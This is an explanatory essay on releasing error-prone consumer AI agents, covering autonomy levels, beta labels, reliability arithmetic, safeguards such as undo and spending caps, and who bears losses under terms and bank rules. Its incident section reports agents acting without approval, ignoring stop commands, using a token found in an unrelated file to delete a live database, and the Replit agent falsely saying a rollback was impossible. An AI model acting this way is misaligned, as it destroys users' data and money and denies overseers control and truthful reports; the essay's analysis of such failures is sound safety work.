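# Releasing unreliable AI agents to the public: who bears the errors, and what should be shown before release

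## AI agents, preview releases and reliability

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a file system or a mail account. By December 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all released agents to ordinary consumers. Between them, these agents send mail, book travel and spend money. Some are offered as finished products, and others under labels such as "beta" or "research preview", by which the company in effect admits that the agent still makes mistakes. People have tolerated unfinished software for decades, but while an unfinished word processor mostly just crashes, an unfinished agent may delete the wrong folder or mail the wrong person.

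### From request to action

Suppose someone asks an AI system to find last year's invoices in their email, put them in one folder and delete the duplicates. A chatbot replies with advice on which words to search for and how to spot a duplicate, and the person then does the searching and deleting.

An agent combines the same kind of language model with software that can execute commands. It first reads the request and any information the software supplies about the mailbox and folders. It then drafts a plan to search, download, compare and delete. To search, the model makes a tool call, which is a command it writes in a fixed format for the software to run. Here the command searches for "invoice" within last year's dates. The software returns the result to the model as text, such as a list of 140 messages. The model checks the list against the request and finds that nine messages have no attachment.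 It then uses more tool calls to save 131 files and delete twelve that look like copies. A longer job repeats this loop many times, and can do so without anyone watching.

Suppose two of the twelve files were corrected invoices that a supplier had sent under the old file names. A person following the chatbot's advice might have noticed this before deleting them, but the agent's user would not find out until tax time.

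In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) also distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm through users who act on what they read, from agents, which can cause it directly. They defined "agent" fairly strictly in their survey of 30 widely used products. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle loosely worded instructions.

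### How much the user still does

Agents vary widely in how often they stop to consult the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts them by the role left to the user. Its examples describe products as they were in June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps when called | Microsoft Copilot |
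| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or before a consequential action | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log and press an off switch | Voyager, a research system |

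Despite its name, OpenAI's Operator sits at the collaborator level. The level numbers do not match those of the better-known scale for driving automation. There are other scales for agents, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several. The scale based on user roles has seen some use. Staufer and colleagues required at least level 2 for entry to their index, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

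Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make the same capable model ask before every step or let it run. Anthropic's browser agent is an example. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user picks from three permission modes, and in the manual mode Claude pauses for approval before each action. In Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the user approves a plan once and Claude works within it, checking back before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. So one product can operate at more than one level, depending on the mode the user picks.

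The same guide bars Claude from some actions altogether, including making purchases and permanently deleting files. These bans limit what Feng and colleagues call "agency", which is what an agent is able to do at all, rather than "autonomy", which is how far it works without its user. An agent that has only a calculator can do very little damage, even if it runs unsupervised all day. Anyone judging a release therefore needs to know both the agent's agency and its autonomy.

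Most newer consumer agents seem to be near level 4, at least where money is involved. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, reads the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This works if the agent can tell which actions need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. It may be hard because some of these actions do not look consequential, such as deleting a duplicate in the invoice example.

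### What the release labels promise

Four labels cover most releases, and they are conventions that each company applies for itself.

- A private preview goes to users whom the company picks or invites. It promises almost nothing, and features may change or vanish.
- A public beta is open to anyone, or to any paying subscriber. The company is implying that the product mostly works, with known faults and thin support.
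- A research preview promises about as little as a beta. The company is still finding out what people do with the product and where it breaks, and access may be open or by invitation.
- General availability is the stage at which a company offers a product as finished and supports it fully. Business customers can often get contract terms on matters such as uptime.

Private previews, betas and research previews are all preview releases. General availability is mainly a promise about support. None of these four labels normally comes with an error rate for the product.

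In practice companies use terms like "research preview", "beta" and "general availability" loosely. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Cowork, an agent that works directly on a user's files, entered research preview on January 12, 2026 and became generally available 87 days later, on April 9. In July Anthropic added a beta feature to Cowork that runs sessions remotely instead of on the user's own machine, so a generally available product now included a part still in beta. Claude Design, a tool for making visual documents, is available on every plan, including the free one, but is still in beta for Enterprise customers. The browser agent is generally available inside Cowork and the coding tool Claude Code, but in beta in the Chrome browser itself.

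OpenAI sells Presence, an agent that talks to businesses' customers, through what it calls a "limited general availability program". The term nearly contradicts itself, but the process looks careful, since OpenAI requires simulations, acceptance testing and a controlled rollout for each deployment. By contrast, OpenAI opened its workspace agents for teams to whole businesses and schools as a research preview, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT workspace agents in preview, free until May 6*.

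A lot can be at stake in a beta release. In November 2026 Anthropic launched a beta that links Claude to a user's bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts, so the user can see balances and ask questions about them.

### The consumer agents of late 2026

OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its $100-a-month Pro plan. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the company tried them on selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan in November. It opened them to all Plus subscribers on December 2. OpenAI now describes Dots as "available globally" on Plus, Pro and two business plans.

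To explain the wait, OpenAI told reporters that work with Pro users had made Dots more reliable and more capable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave other reasons to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*: the feature uses a lot of computing power, and a limited rollout would help the company learn how people use it. These are all sensible reasons to go slowly, but they don't show how often Dots makes errors.

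Anthropic opened its rival product, Claude Duet, as a research preview on October 21. American subscribers had to join a waitlist, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Duet was still an invitation-only research preview on November 26, when CoRRiENTE's *AnthropicのAIエージェント「Claude Duet」、日本でも研究プレビュー開始* (2026) reported the first invitations in Japan. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can still misjudge which tasks deserve attention, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026).

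Google launched its agent in May as Gemini Spark, a feature for paying subscribers, and now calls it Tasks in Gemini. It has been free in six countries since November 17 (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). The same day, it gained the ability to phone businesses, schedule appointments and buy things (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). Meta's Muse plans towards a goal the user sets, sends email and books travel. Meta launched it in Japan on October 23 (CoRRiENTE, 2026, *MetaのAIエージェント「Muse」日本で提供開始*). Google's and OpenAI's announcements emphasize who can now get the product, while Anthropic's emphasize the stage of testing.

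Duet may be less reliable than Dots, or Anthropic may be slower to drop a label. Finding out would take comparable error figures for both products, and companies have been reluctant to publish such figures. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four of the 30 products they indexed. They found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries.

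### Success rate and reliability

Developers mostly test agents by success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes a broader idea, reliability, from safety-critical engineering and splits it into four parts: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad the consequences are when it does. The paper adds that a more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable.

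Two agents could have the same 90 percent success rate in a table but fail in different ways. A patchy agent, given ten kinds of task in equal numbers, might do nine kinds perfectly and always fail at the tenth, reading scanned documents. An erratic agent might fail one time in ten at any kind of task, with no pattern.

Suppose two AI agents each get 90 percent of their tasks right. The patchy agent fails only on scans, while the erratic agent is equally likely to fail on any task. With 20 tasks a week, each will fail about twice. The patchy agent's user soon learns not to give it scans, and the other 18 tasks come out right. The erratic agent's user can't tell which tasks to avoid and has to check all 20 results to find the errors. If the erratic agent's failures are independent, its chance of a week without any is about 12 percent (0.9^20). If asked to do the same task five times, the patchy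 agent will succeed every time or fail every time, whereas the erratic agent has a 59 percent chance of getting all five attempts right, whichever task it is.

The patchy agent's advantage depends on someone knowing which tasks it fails. Until users discover that it fails on scans, or its maker tells them, it will ruin every scan they give it. The comparison so far also leaves out how much harm each failure does. If the patchy agent fails by deleting the scan and the erratic agent fails by leaving a draft unsent, most people would be better off with the erratic one.

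### An invented agent for mail and files

Ninety percent is a low bar, so this example uses a much better product, an invented agent that handles mail and files. Each user gives it 20 tasks a week. Once in every 20,000 tasks, it makes a destructive error, meaning it does something nobody asked for that is impossible or expensive to undo. The average loss per error is $2,000. These figures are illustrative, and a real agent could easily be ten times better or worse.

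At this rate, a single user who gives an agent 20 tasks a week, or 1,040 a year, would see a destructive error about once every 19 years, which looks acceptable for that user.

| Users | Tasks per week | Destructive errors per week | Loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 1,000 | $2 million |

The agent is equally good in both rows. When a company moves it from a small preview release to general availability, the agent itself doesn't change, but a thousand people a week now lose something they cannot easily get back. A million people also get nearly 20 million chores done every week, none of which would get done if the company kept the agent in the laboratory until it was perfect. These figures raise the question of when it is right to let the public use a product known to fail.

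## Listing the ways an agent can fail and limiting the damage

Before a company can judge whether an agent's errors are acceptable, it has to know what they are. Engineers have a standard procedure for this called failure mode and effects analysis. The US military wrote it down in 1949, and NASA and the car industry adopted it later. A team goes through each part of a system and asks what can go wrong, how bad that would be, how often it will happen, and whether anyone would notice in time.

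In the invoice example, the search can miss a message. This may happen fairly often, but it does little harm because the message is still in the mailbox. The agent can also delete a corrected invoice that looked like a duplicate. This is rarer but does more harm, and the user may not notice until tax time. So the team should spend most of its effort on the deletion step, even if most of the failures it sees in testing are bad searches.

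In the traditional version, the team scores severity, frequency and difficulty of noticing from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three. This can give a minor failure the same score as a disastrous one. For example, a clumsy phrase in an email might score 2 for severity, 8 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of noticing, while the deletion of a company's only database scores 10, 1 and 8. Both come to 80, although the deletion deserves more effort to prevent. In 2019 the car industry's joint handbook replaced the multiplication with a lookup table that puts severity first. Software companies can often do better than either method by using their products' logs to estimate the number of errors per week, the share that nobody catches in time, and the dollars lost.

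"In time" means before the damage becomes permanent. A user who takes three weeks to notice a deletion can still recover the file if the trash folder keeps it for 30 days, but even five minutes is too late if the file was permanently deleted after one second.

Users will ask for too many different tasks to list, so it's easier to list the agent's actions, such as reading, moving, deleting, sending and paying. That works for an agent with only a few tools. An agent that can type commands into a computer can do anything the computer allows, so the team has to list every folder, account and password the agent could find.

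### Four severity classes

| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuisance | The user can put it right in minutes at almost no cost | An invoice in the wrong folder; a deleted file that the user restores from the trash |
| 2. Setback | It costs some hours or up to a few hundred dollars | An unwanted grocery order; a muddled calendar that makes someone miss a meeting |
| 3. Serious loss | It costs thousands of dollars or weeks of work, or exposes something private | The only copy of a year's lecture notes deleted; a salary list mailed to the wrong person |
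| 4. Serious injury or ruinous loss | Someone is badly hurt, or loses their savings or their business | A small company's only customer records deleted; a household's savings sent to a stranger |

Most destructive errors belong in classes 3 and 4. The boundaries are rough and depend on who suffers the loss, since losing $5,000 only annoys some people but leaves others unable to pay the rent. The US military's safety standard also has four classes, but it counts any loss under $100,000 as "negligible", a threshold that may suit a weapons program but is too high for a household. The victim may also be a third party who never used the agent, like the employees on that salary list.

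A team should rate a failure by the damage it would do without luck. Several people in the incidents below got their data back, but some of them had done nothing to ensure they could.

### When the only safeguard is an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, it still ran a command that emptied the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked.

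Lemkin's order was only text given to the model, and nothing in Replit's software prevented the agent from running the command. The agent was also working directly on the live database when it could have been working on a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The agent's false report about the rollback is also worrying, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up data that was still there.

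OpenAI's Operator made a much cheaper mistake of the same kind in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees and tip. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before completing a purchase, and acknowledged to Fowler that Operator had not asked. This safeguard depended on the model detecting that it was about to buy something, and when it didn't ask, the payment went through. Fowler's loss was small, but the same failure with a plane ticket would have cost far more.

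In the best-known case, from February 2026, Summer Yue connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and told it to seek her approval before acting. Yue is Meta's director of alignment, so her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job fills that space, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the summary left out her instruction to ask first, and the agent began acting on her emails without approval. Her repeated commands to stop had no effect, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut it down there.

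It is unclear how many emails the Meta AI director lost. The database's entry describes the agent as "attempting" to delete emails, whereas the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says it deleted hundreds. The OECD entry is AI-generated, so it isn't strong evidence for the number. In both accounts, the agent acted without approval and remote commands failed to stop it.

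Yue wrote on X that she had first tested the same setup on a small inbox, where it worked well, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered the compaction. Her trial could not have revealed the failure, because the test inbox was too small to cause it.

### Passwords and backups within reach

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. In late April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Together with later reports, it gives an unusually complete chain of events:

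1. During a routine task the agent ran into a problem with a credential. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume, in effect the disk that held the database.
2. To do so it needed an access token, which is a long password for programs. It searched the company's files and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The same token also permitted almost anything else at Railway, the company that hosted the database, including the deletion of volumes.
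4. The agent sent Railway a single request. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume at once.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they went too. The newest backup anywhere else was three months old.

Only the first of these was a mistake by the model. If PocketOS or Railway had fixed any one of the other four, PocketOS would have lost at most a day or so of data. A team that listed only what Cursor was supposed to do would have missed "deletes the customer database", because nobody had meant to give it that power. To find that risk, the team would have had to search the files for passwords, as the agent did, and check what each one gave access to.

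Accounts differ about the agent's access to the live system. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* describes the developer as giving the model that access. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, wrote that PocketOS did not know the token was so powerful, and that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the token was in a file that the agent could read, which amounts to access whether or not anyone intended it.

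The reported size of the loss also changed over time. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds, the outage lasted 30 hours, and the data was recovered two days later. So PocketOS probably lost little data permanently, but its customers, who had never chosen to use Cursor, spent a weekend without their bookings.

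Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Anyone who deleted a volume in its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command got no grace period, according to Railway's explanation in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Another customer had lost a volume this way on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. The safeguard covered only people, who delete slowly and usually know what they're deleting. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48 hours to every deletion.

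### Folders that lead somewhere else

In September 2026 a developer on Reddit reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror copy of his project on a Windows computer. The agent found that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so it wrote its own script to clear out the old copy first.

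The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there, when it should have removed only the junctions themselves. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The deletions also damaged the project's local Git folder, which stores the history of every file, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. The script had already finished by the time the agent told him to stop and read because it had broken something.

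This incident is known only from one person's account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale, and according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* the Reddit post has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause, but it relies on TechRadar's report, so it adds little confirmation. The mechanism is still entirely believable, because agents have misjudged where a folder ends before.

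In December 2025, for example, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) reproduces the command, which listed three project folders to remove and then "~/", the shorthand for the user's whole home folder. Because of those two stray characters, the command deleted the desktop, documents, stored passwords and years of family photos, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. (Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a reason to collect such stories.) Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it. Programmers have wiped their own disks with this kind of slip for decades, but they type the command themselves and may reread it before pressing Enter. Agents are meant to run commands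 without anyone having to do either.

### A cause that nobody has explained

William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude admitting that it had deleted his files. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), which draws on Baude's November 5 post on X, lists the final syllabus for his current course and his 2023 constitutional law notes among the losses. Claude had found one wrong page reference and had not finished the edits. It suggested that he try Dropbox, the online storage service, and he recovered everything from there.

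The published accounts don't explain why Claude deleted anything. It may have misread a folder boundary or made a mistake while replacing the old files, but that is guesswork. The reason hardly mattered for Baude, because Dropbox keeps deleted files for a while. An undo has a large advantage over most other protections because it also covers deletions that the team didn't predict and so couldn't forbid.

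A backup has to work, though. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*'s Swedish version, a television competition, weeks before its release. The producers' backup system had failed, so they had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. TV4 may have a point, since somebody had presumably given the agent access to the production server, but a release decision has to allow for people who do that.

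### What the limits cost

Existing remedies could address all of these incidents. System administrators have used most of these remedies for decades, but each makes an agent less useful.

| What went wrong | Where | Ordinary limit | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lost or ignored an instruction | Yue, Replit | Narrow permissions: let the agent read and label, but not delete | The user does the deleting |
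| The agent bought something without asking | Operator | A spending cap that the payment system enforces | The agent can't finish larger purchases alone |
| A password was too powerful | PocketOS | Narrow passwords that soon expire | More setup, and more jobs that stop halfway for lack of access |
| The agent worked on the only live version | Replit, 48,000 files | A trial copy, with changes carried over after a check | Slower work and an extra step for the user |
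| Deletion took effect at once | PocketOS | Delayed deletion | Storage, and data that stays around after the user wants it gone |
| The backups disappeared with the data | PocketOS | Separate backups that the agent can't touch | Storage, and the loss of any work since the last copy |
| The stop command failed | Yue | A stop button that works outside the model | Jobs left half finished |

Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these safeguards, since an agent cannot delete an inbox if its account has no power to delete. They also reduce the agent's usefulness the most. An agent that can only label emails cannot clear out a user's 4,000 old newsletters. The alternative is to let the agent delete but have it ask the user each time, which works only if the user reads the question.

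A spending cap limits losses even if nobody knows how reliable the agent is. With a cap of $50 a week, an agent can waste at most $50 a week, even if it buys eggs every day. The cap will also block a $300 flight that the user wants, so the user needs an easy way to raise it for one purchase, and the agent must not be able to raise it.

A team can test how an agent handles files by copying a folder, running the agent on the copy and comparing the result with the original. This works poorly for anything that involves other people, since a copy can't show how a customer will react to a strange email. As Yue found, the copy also has to be as large and messy as the original. A simpler test is a dry run, in which the script only lists what it would delete. If the developer with the Windows junctions had seen a list of some 55,000 files where he expected about 7,000, he would probably have stopped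 there.

Antipov also points to Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts the files that its commands can touch but which the developer may not have been able to use. On Windows, the built-in version needs an additional Linux system to run. A company that lists failures for a general release should count a safeguard only for users whose machines have it, and has to include the failures that other users could face.

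Railway's experience shows roughly how delayed deletion works in practice. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that the software delays deletion by default, calculates when the volume will actually be deleted, and marks it as scheduled. Railway also emails the customer a link to restore it. One customer who wanted a volume deleted immediately learned in the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody could shorten the 48-hour delay. Another, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. Both problems are irritating, but a clear "deletion pending" label could mostly fix the second, and neither is nearly as serious as losing a database.

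Delaying deletion is more awkward when someone deletes a file because it is private. A person who removes medical records from a shared computer does not want them to remain there for a month. The simplest answer is to let users permanently delete files themselves but never let the agent do it.

Backups need the same separation. Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly and monthly copies and keeps the monthly ones for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. But when PocketOS lost its volume, one command could remove the copies along with the original. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, and it offers agents a connection with short-lived passwords, so they don't need permanent ones stored on disk (daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*).

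A stop button would have helped less in these incidents than any other safeguard, though it may be the one people trust most. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The script on the Windows computer deleted about 540 files a second while Baude was at lunch. Only Yue was watching and had a chance to intervene, but her commands had no effect. One plausible reason is that a message typed to an agent is just more text for the model, which may not process it until the current step is over, or may not follow it. A stop button has to bypass the model, by ending the program or cancelling its passwords, and it has to work from a phone.

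A stop is more useful together with a speed limit. If the software pauses after every 100 deletions until the user agrees to continue, the user has time to react. But the old copy in the Windows case had 7,332 files that the agent was supposed to delete, so that limit would have interrupted a correct job 73 times. It would be better for the agent to state in advance how many files it will delete, and for the software to halt the job if the agent exceeds that number. In the Windows case, the developer would still have lost some live files, but at most 7,332 instead of 48,218.

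### A 30-day undo for the invented agent

With a million users, the hypothetical agent for mail and files makes 1,000 destructive errors a week, which cost $2 million. The table splits this total into four kinds of failure, then shows the effect of adding an undo feature that keeps every deleted or overwritten item for 30 days where the agent can't reach it. The split and the percentages are also hypothetical.

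| Failure | Errors per week | Average loss | Noticed within 30 days | Permanent losses with undo | Weekly loss without undo | Weekly loss with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file the user needs | 500 | $2,000 | 90% | 50 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Deletes mail the user needs | 250 | $1,000 | 80% | 50 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Overwrites a file with a worse version | 150 | $2,000 | 60% | 60 | $300,000 | $120,000 |
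| Sends a private file to the wrong person | 100 | $4,500 | No undo possible | 100 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | $2,000 | | 260 | $2,000,000 | $720,000 |

The undo turns 740 of the 1,000 errors from serious losses into nuisances. Finding and restoring each item still takes the user a few minutes, worth perhaps $10, or $7,400 in total. Even so, the weekly loss falls by nearly two-thirds, and the rate of destructive errors falls from one in 20,000 tasks to about one in 77,000. To match that rate by improving the model alone, the company would have to cut these errors by 74%.

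The agent itself has not improved. It still gets the same 1,000 tasks wrong, and if its success rate was 95 percent, it is still 95 percent. A buyer who compared the two versions by success rate would see no difference.

The undo also changes which failure to address next. Deleted files caused half of the original loss. With the undo, overwritten files cause more loss than deleted ones, because users have no reason to check a file that has the right name and is in the right place. Private files sent to the wrong person, which a trash folder can't bring back, were only a tenth of the errors but make up more than 60 percent of the remaining loss.

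The company could hold any message that carries an attachment to a new address until the user approves it. Suppose this happens once a week per user, takes ten seconds, and catches half of the wrong messages. A million users would then spend about 2,800 hours a week on approvals to prevent 50 errors that would have cost $225,000, which is about $81 saved per hour. That is probably worthwhile, but not by a wide margin, and the benefit disappears if people approve without looking.

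The undo feature is much cheaper. If each user deletes or replaces a gigabyte a month, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the feature costs about $20,000 a month. It prevents more than $1.2 million in losses a week. But the company would pay for the storage, while most of the savings would go to its users.

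## Working out who pays for an agent's errors

When an agent destroys something, whoever needed it bears the loss unless a contract, a law or an insurance policy shifts that loss to someone else.

### Following one $2,000 loss

Suppose the invented mail and file agent permanently deletes the only copies of a freelance photographer's pictures of a client's new products. Retaking them costs the photographer $1,600 in studio hire and unpaid time, and the client loses $400 because its brochure comes out late.

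The photographer complains, and the company that makes the agent gives a $20 refund for one month's subscription. Answering the complaint takes $60 of staff time. There is also a 50 percent chance that the photographer cancels, which would lose the company about $240 in future profit, so the expected loss from cancellation is about $120.

| Party | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer (user) | Takes the pictures again and gets $20 back | $1,580 |
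| Client (third party) | Puts up with the delay | $400 |
| Company that makes the agent | $20 refund, $180 in support and lost custom | $200 |
| Payment provider | No payment went wrong | $0 |
| Insurer | The photographer's policy does not cover deleted files | $0 |

The company's $200 equals 10 percent of the original $2,000 loss, but $180 of it is support costs and lost business, which don't reduce that loss. The $180 brings total costs to $2,180, and the photographer and the client together still bear 99 percent of the original loss.

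The company's 10 percent share of the losses affects which safeguards are worth its money. With a million users and 1,000 destructive errors a week, the company loses $200,000 a week and everyone else loses nearly $2 million. The 30-day undo is clearly worth it, saving the company about $148,000 a week for roughly $5,000 in storage. But suppose another safeguard costs $500,000 a week and prevents half of the errors. It would save users and third parties about $1 million a week and the company only $100,000, so a company that considered only its own finances would not build it.

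These figures are invented, and the true share could be far from 10 percent. It would be close to zero if users blamed themselves or never noticed the loss. It could exceed 100 percent if one error got into the newspapers and drove away thousands of customers.

The share also depends on how many companies are involved in providing the agent. If a start-up had built it on a model rented from OpenAI, the start-up would bear the $200 and could probably recover none of it. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's business terms under which OpenAI has no liability in connection with beta services.

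### What users accept when they sign up

OpenAI added a section on agents to its terms on September 30, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of Dots are responsible for what the agent does and shares on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set suitable limits, review its actions and messages, and watch their accounts for errors. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users take responsibility for all of Claude's actions and agree not to rely on them without checking them independently. Requiring users to check an agent's actions conflicts with the product's main attraction, which is that nobody has to watch it. Checking also doesn't help with a permanent deletion, because the user can check it only after it has happened.

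OpenAI and Anthropic both provide their services "as is" and limit what a user can claim. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the limit at the last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses six months' fees or $100. If the photographer had paid $20 a month for a year, they could claim at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Google's 2024 general terms for American users set a limit of $200 or a year's fees. The photographer would probably recover less than these limits, because OpenAI excludes liability for lost data and Anthropic excludes damages of nearly every kind. The $20 refund in the example is probably a gesture of goodwill.

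Anthropic's terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and losses. If the photographer's client sued Anthropic over the late brochure, Anthropic could ask the photographer to pay its costs and losses, including reasonable lawyers' fees. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organizations.

Joining an OpenAI beta changes very little for consumers, because the ordinary terms already give them little protection. In its separate clause for previews and betas, OpenAI does not promise that a user's content will be "secure or not lost or damaged", but its ordinary terms exclude the same promise in almost the same words. Business customers have more to lose, since their contracts may include indemnities that OpenAI withholds for beta services.

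Robinhood, an American stockbroker, has a more useful arrangement. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, its accounts for agents keep the money separate, let customers set hard spending limits and have a one-tap off button. The customer still takes "all risk" for the agent's orders, but can limit that risk in advance.

These terms apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for Europe and Britain. In the United States it also requires most disputes to go to arbitration, with no class actions, unless the user opts out within 30 days. The photographer could still go to a small claims court, but would have to overcome the liability limit there. The ban on class actions probably matters more, because few lawyers would take on a single $2,000 case. If a thousand people each lost $2,000 in a week, their combined claim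 of $2 million would interest a law firm.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the agent had instead booked a $2,000 flight for the wrong week. OpenAI requires users to raise payment errors promptly with their bank or payment provider. The bank would probably reply that the payment was authorized.

In the United States, Regulation E limits what customers lose through unauthorized electronic transfers from their bank accounts. For a lost or stolen card, the limit is usually $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days. But a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account (Colliander 2026, *Bankerna*), unless the customer had already told the bank that the permission had ended. The official commentary applies this even to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed.

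No court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The answer may make little difference, because if the agent is only a tool, the customer used it to make the transfer, which is still authorized. Users have a better argument if a criminal hijacked the agent, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2021 that customers tricked into sharing their login details had not given the thief access.

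Credit card rules don't help much either. A cardholder can dispute a charge for something that never arrived or was not as described, but here the airline sold exactly the flight that the agent ordered. The user's best hope is the airline's cancellation policy, which often requires noticing the mistake within a day.

Since November 24, Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent goes beyond what the customer authorized, and it does not promise to check or monitor them. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made the customer responsible for all of a human delegate's actions on the account, "including those you did not want or intend". But a customer can sue an accountant who misuses the account, whereas an agent has no money and its maker may have limited its own liability to a few hundred dollars.

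Wells Fargo's customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson said the bank cannot always see this, because customers can give and withdraw permission outside its systems. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that they had told the agent to stop, but it carried on. Summer Yue's agent, for example, ignored her commands to stop.

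JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, according to Hong (2026) in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. Under its new terms, a customer who lets one in anyway bears all the losses. Colliander reports that Citi's customers are responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, but that these terms do not apply to Citi's own agents.

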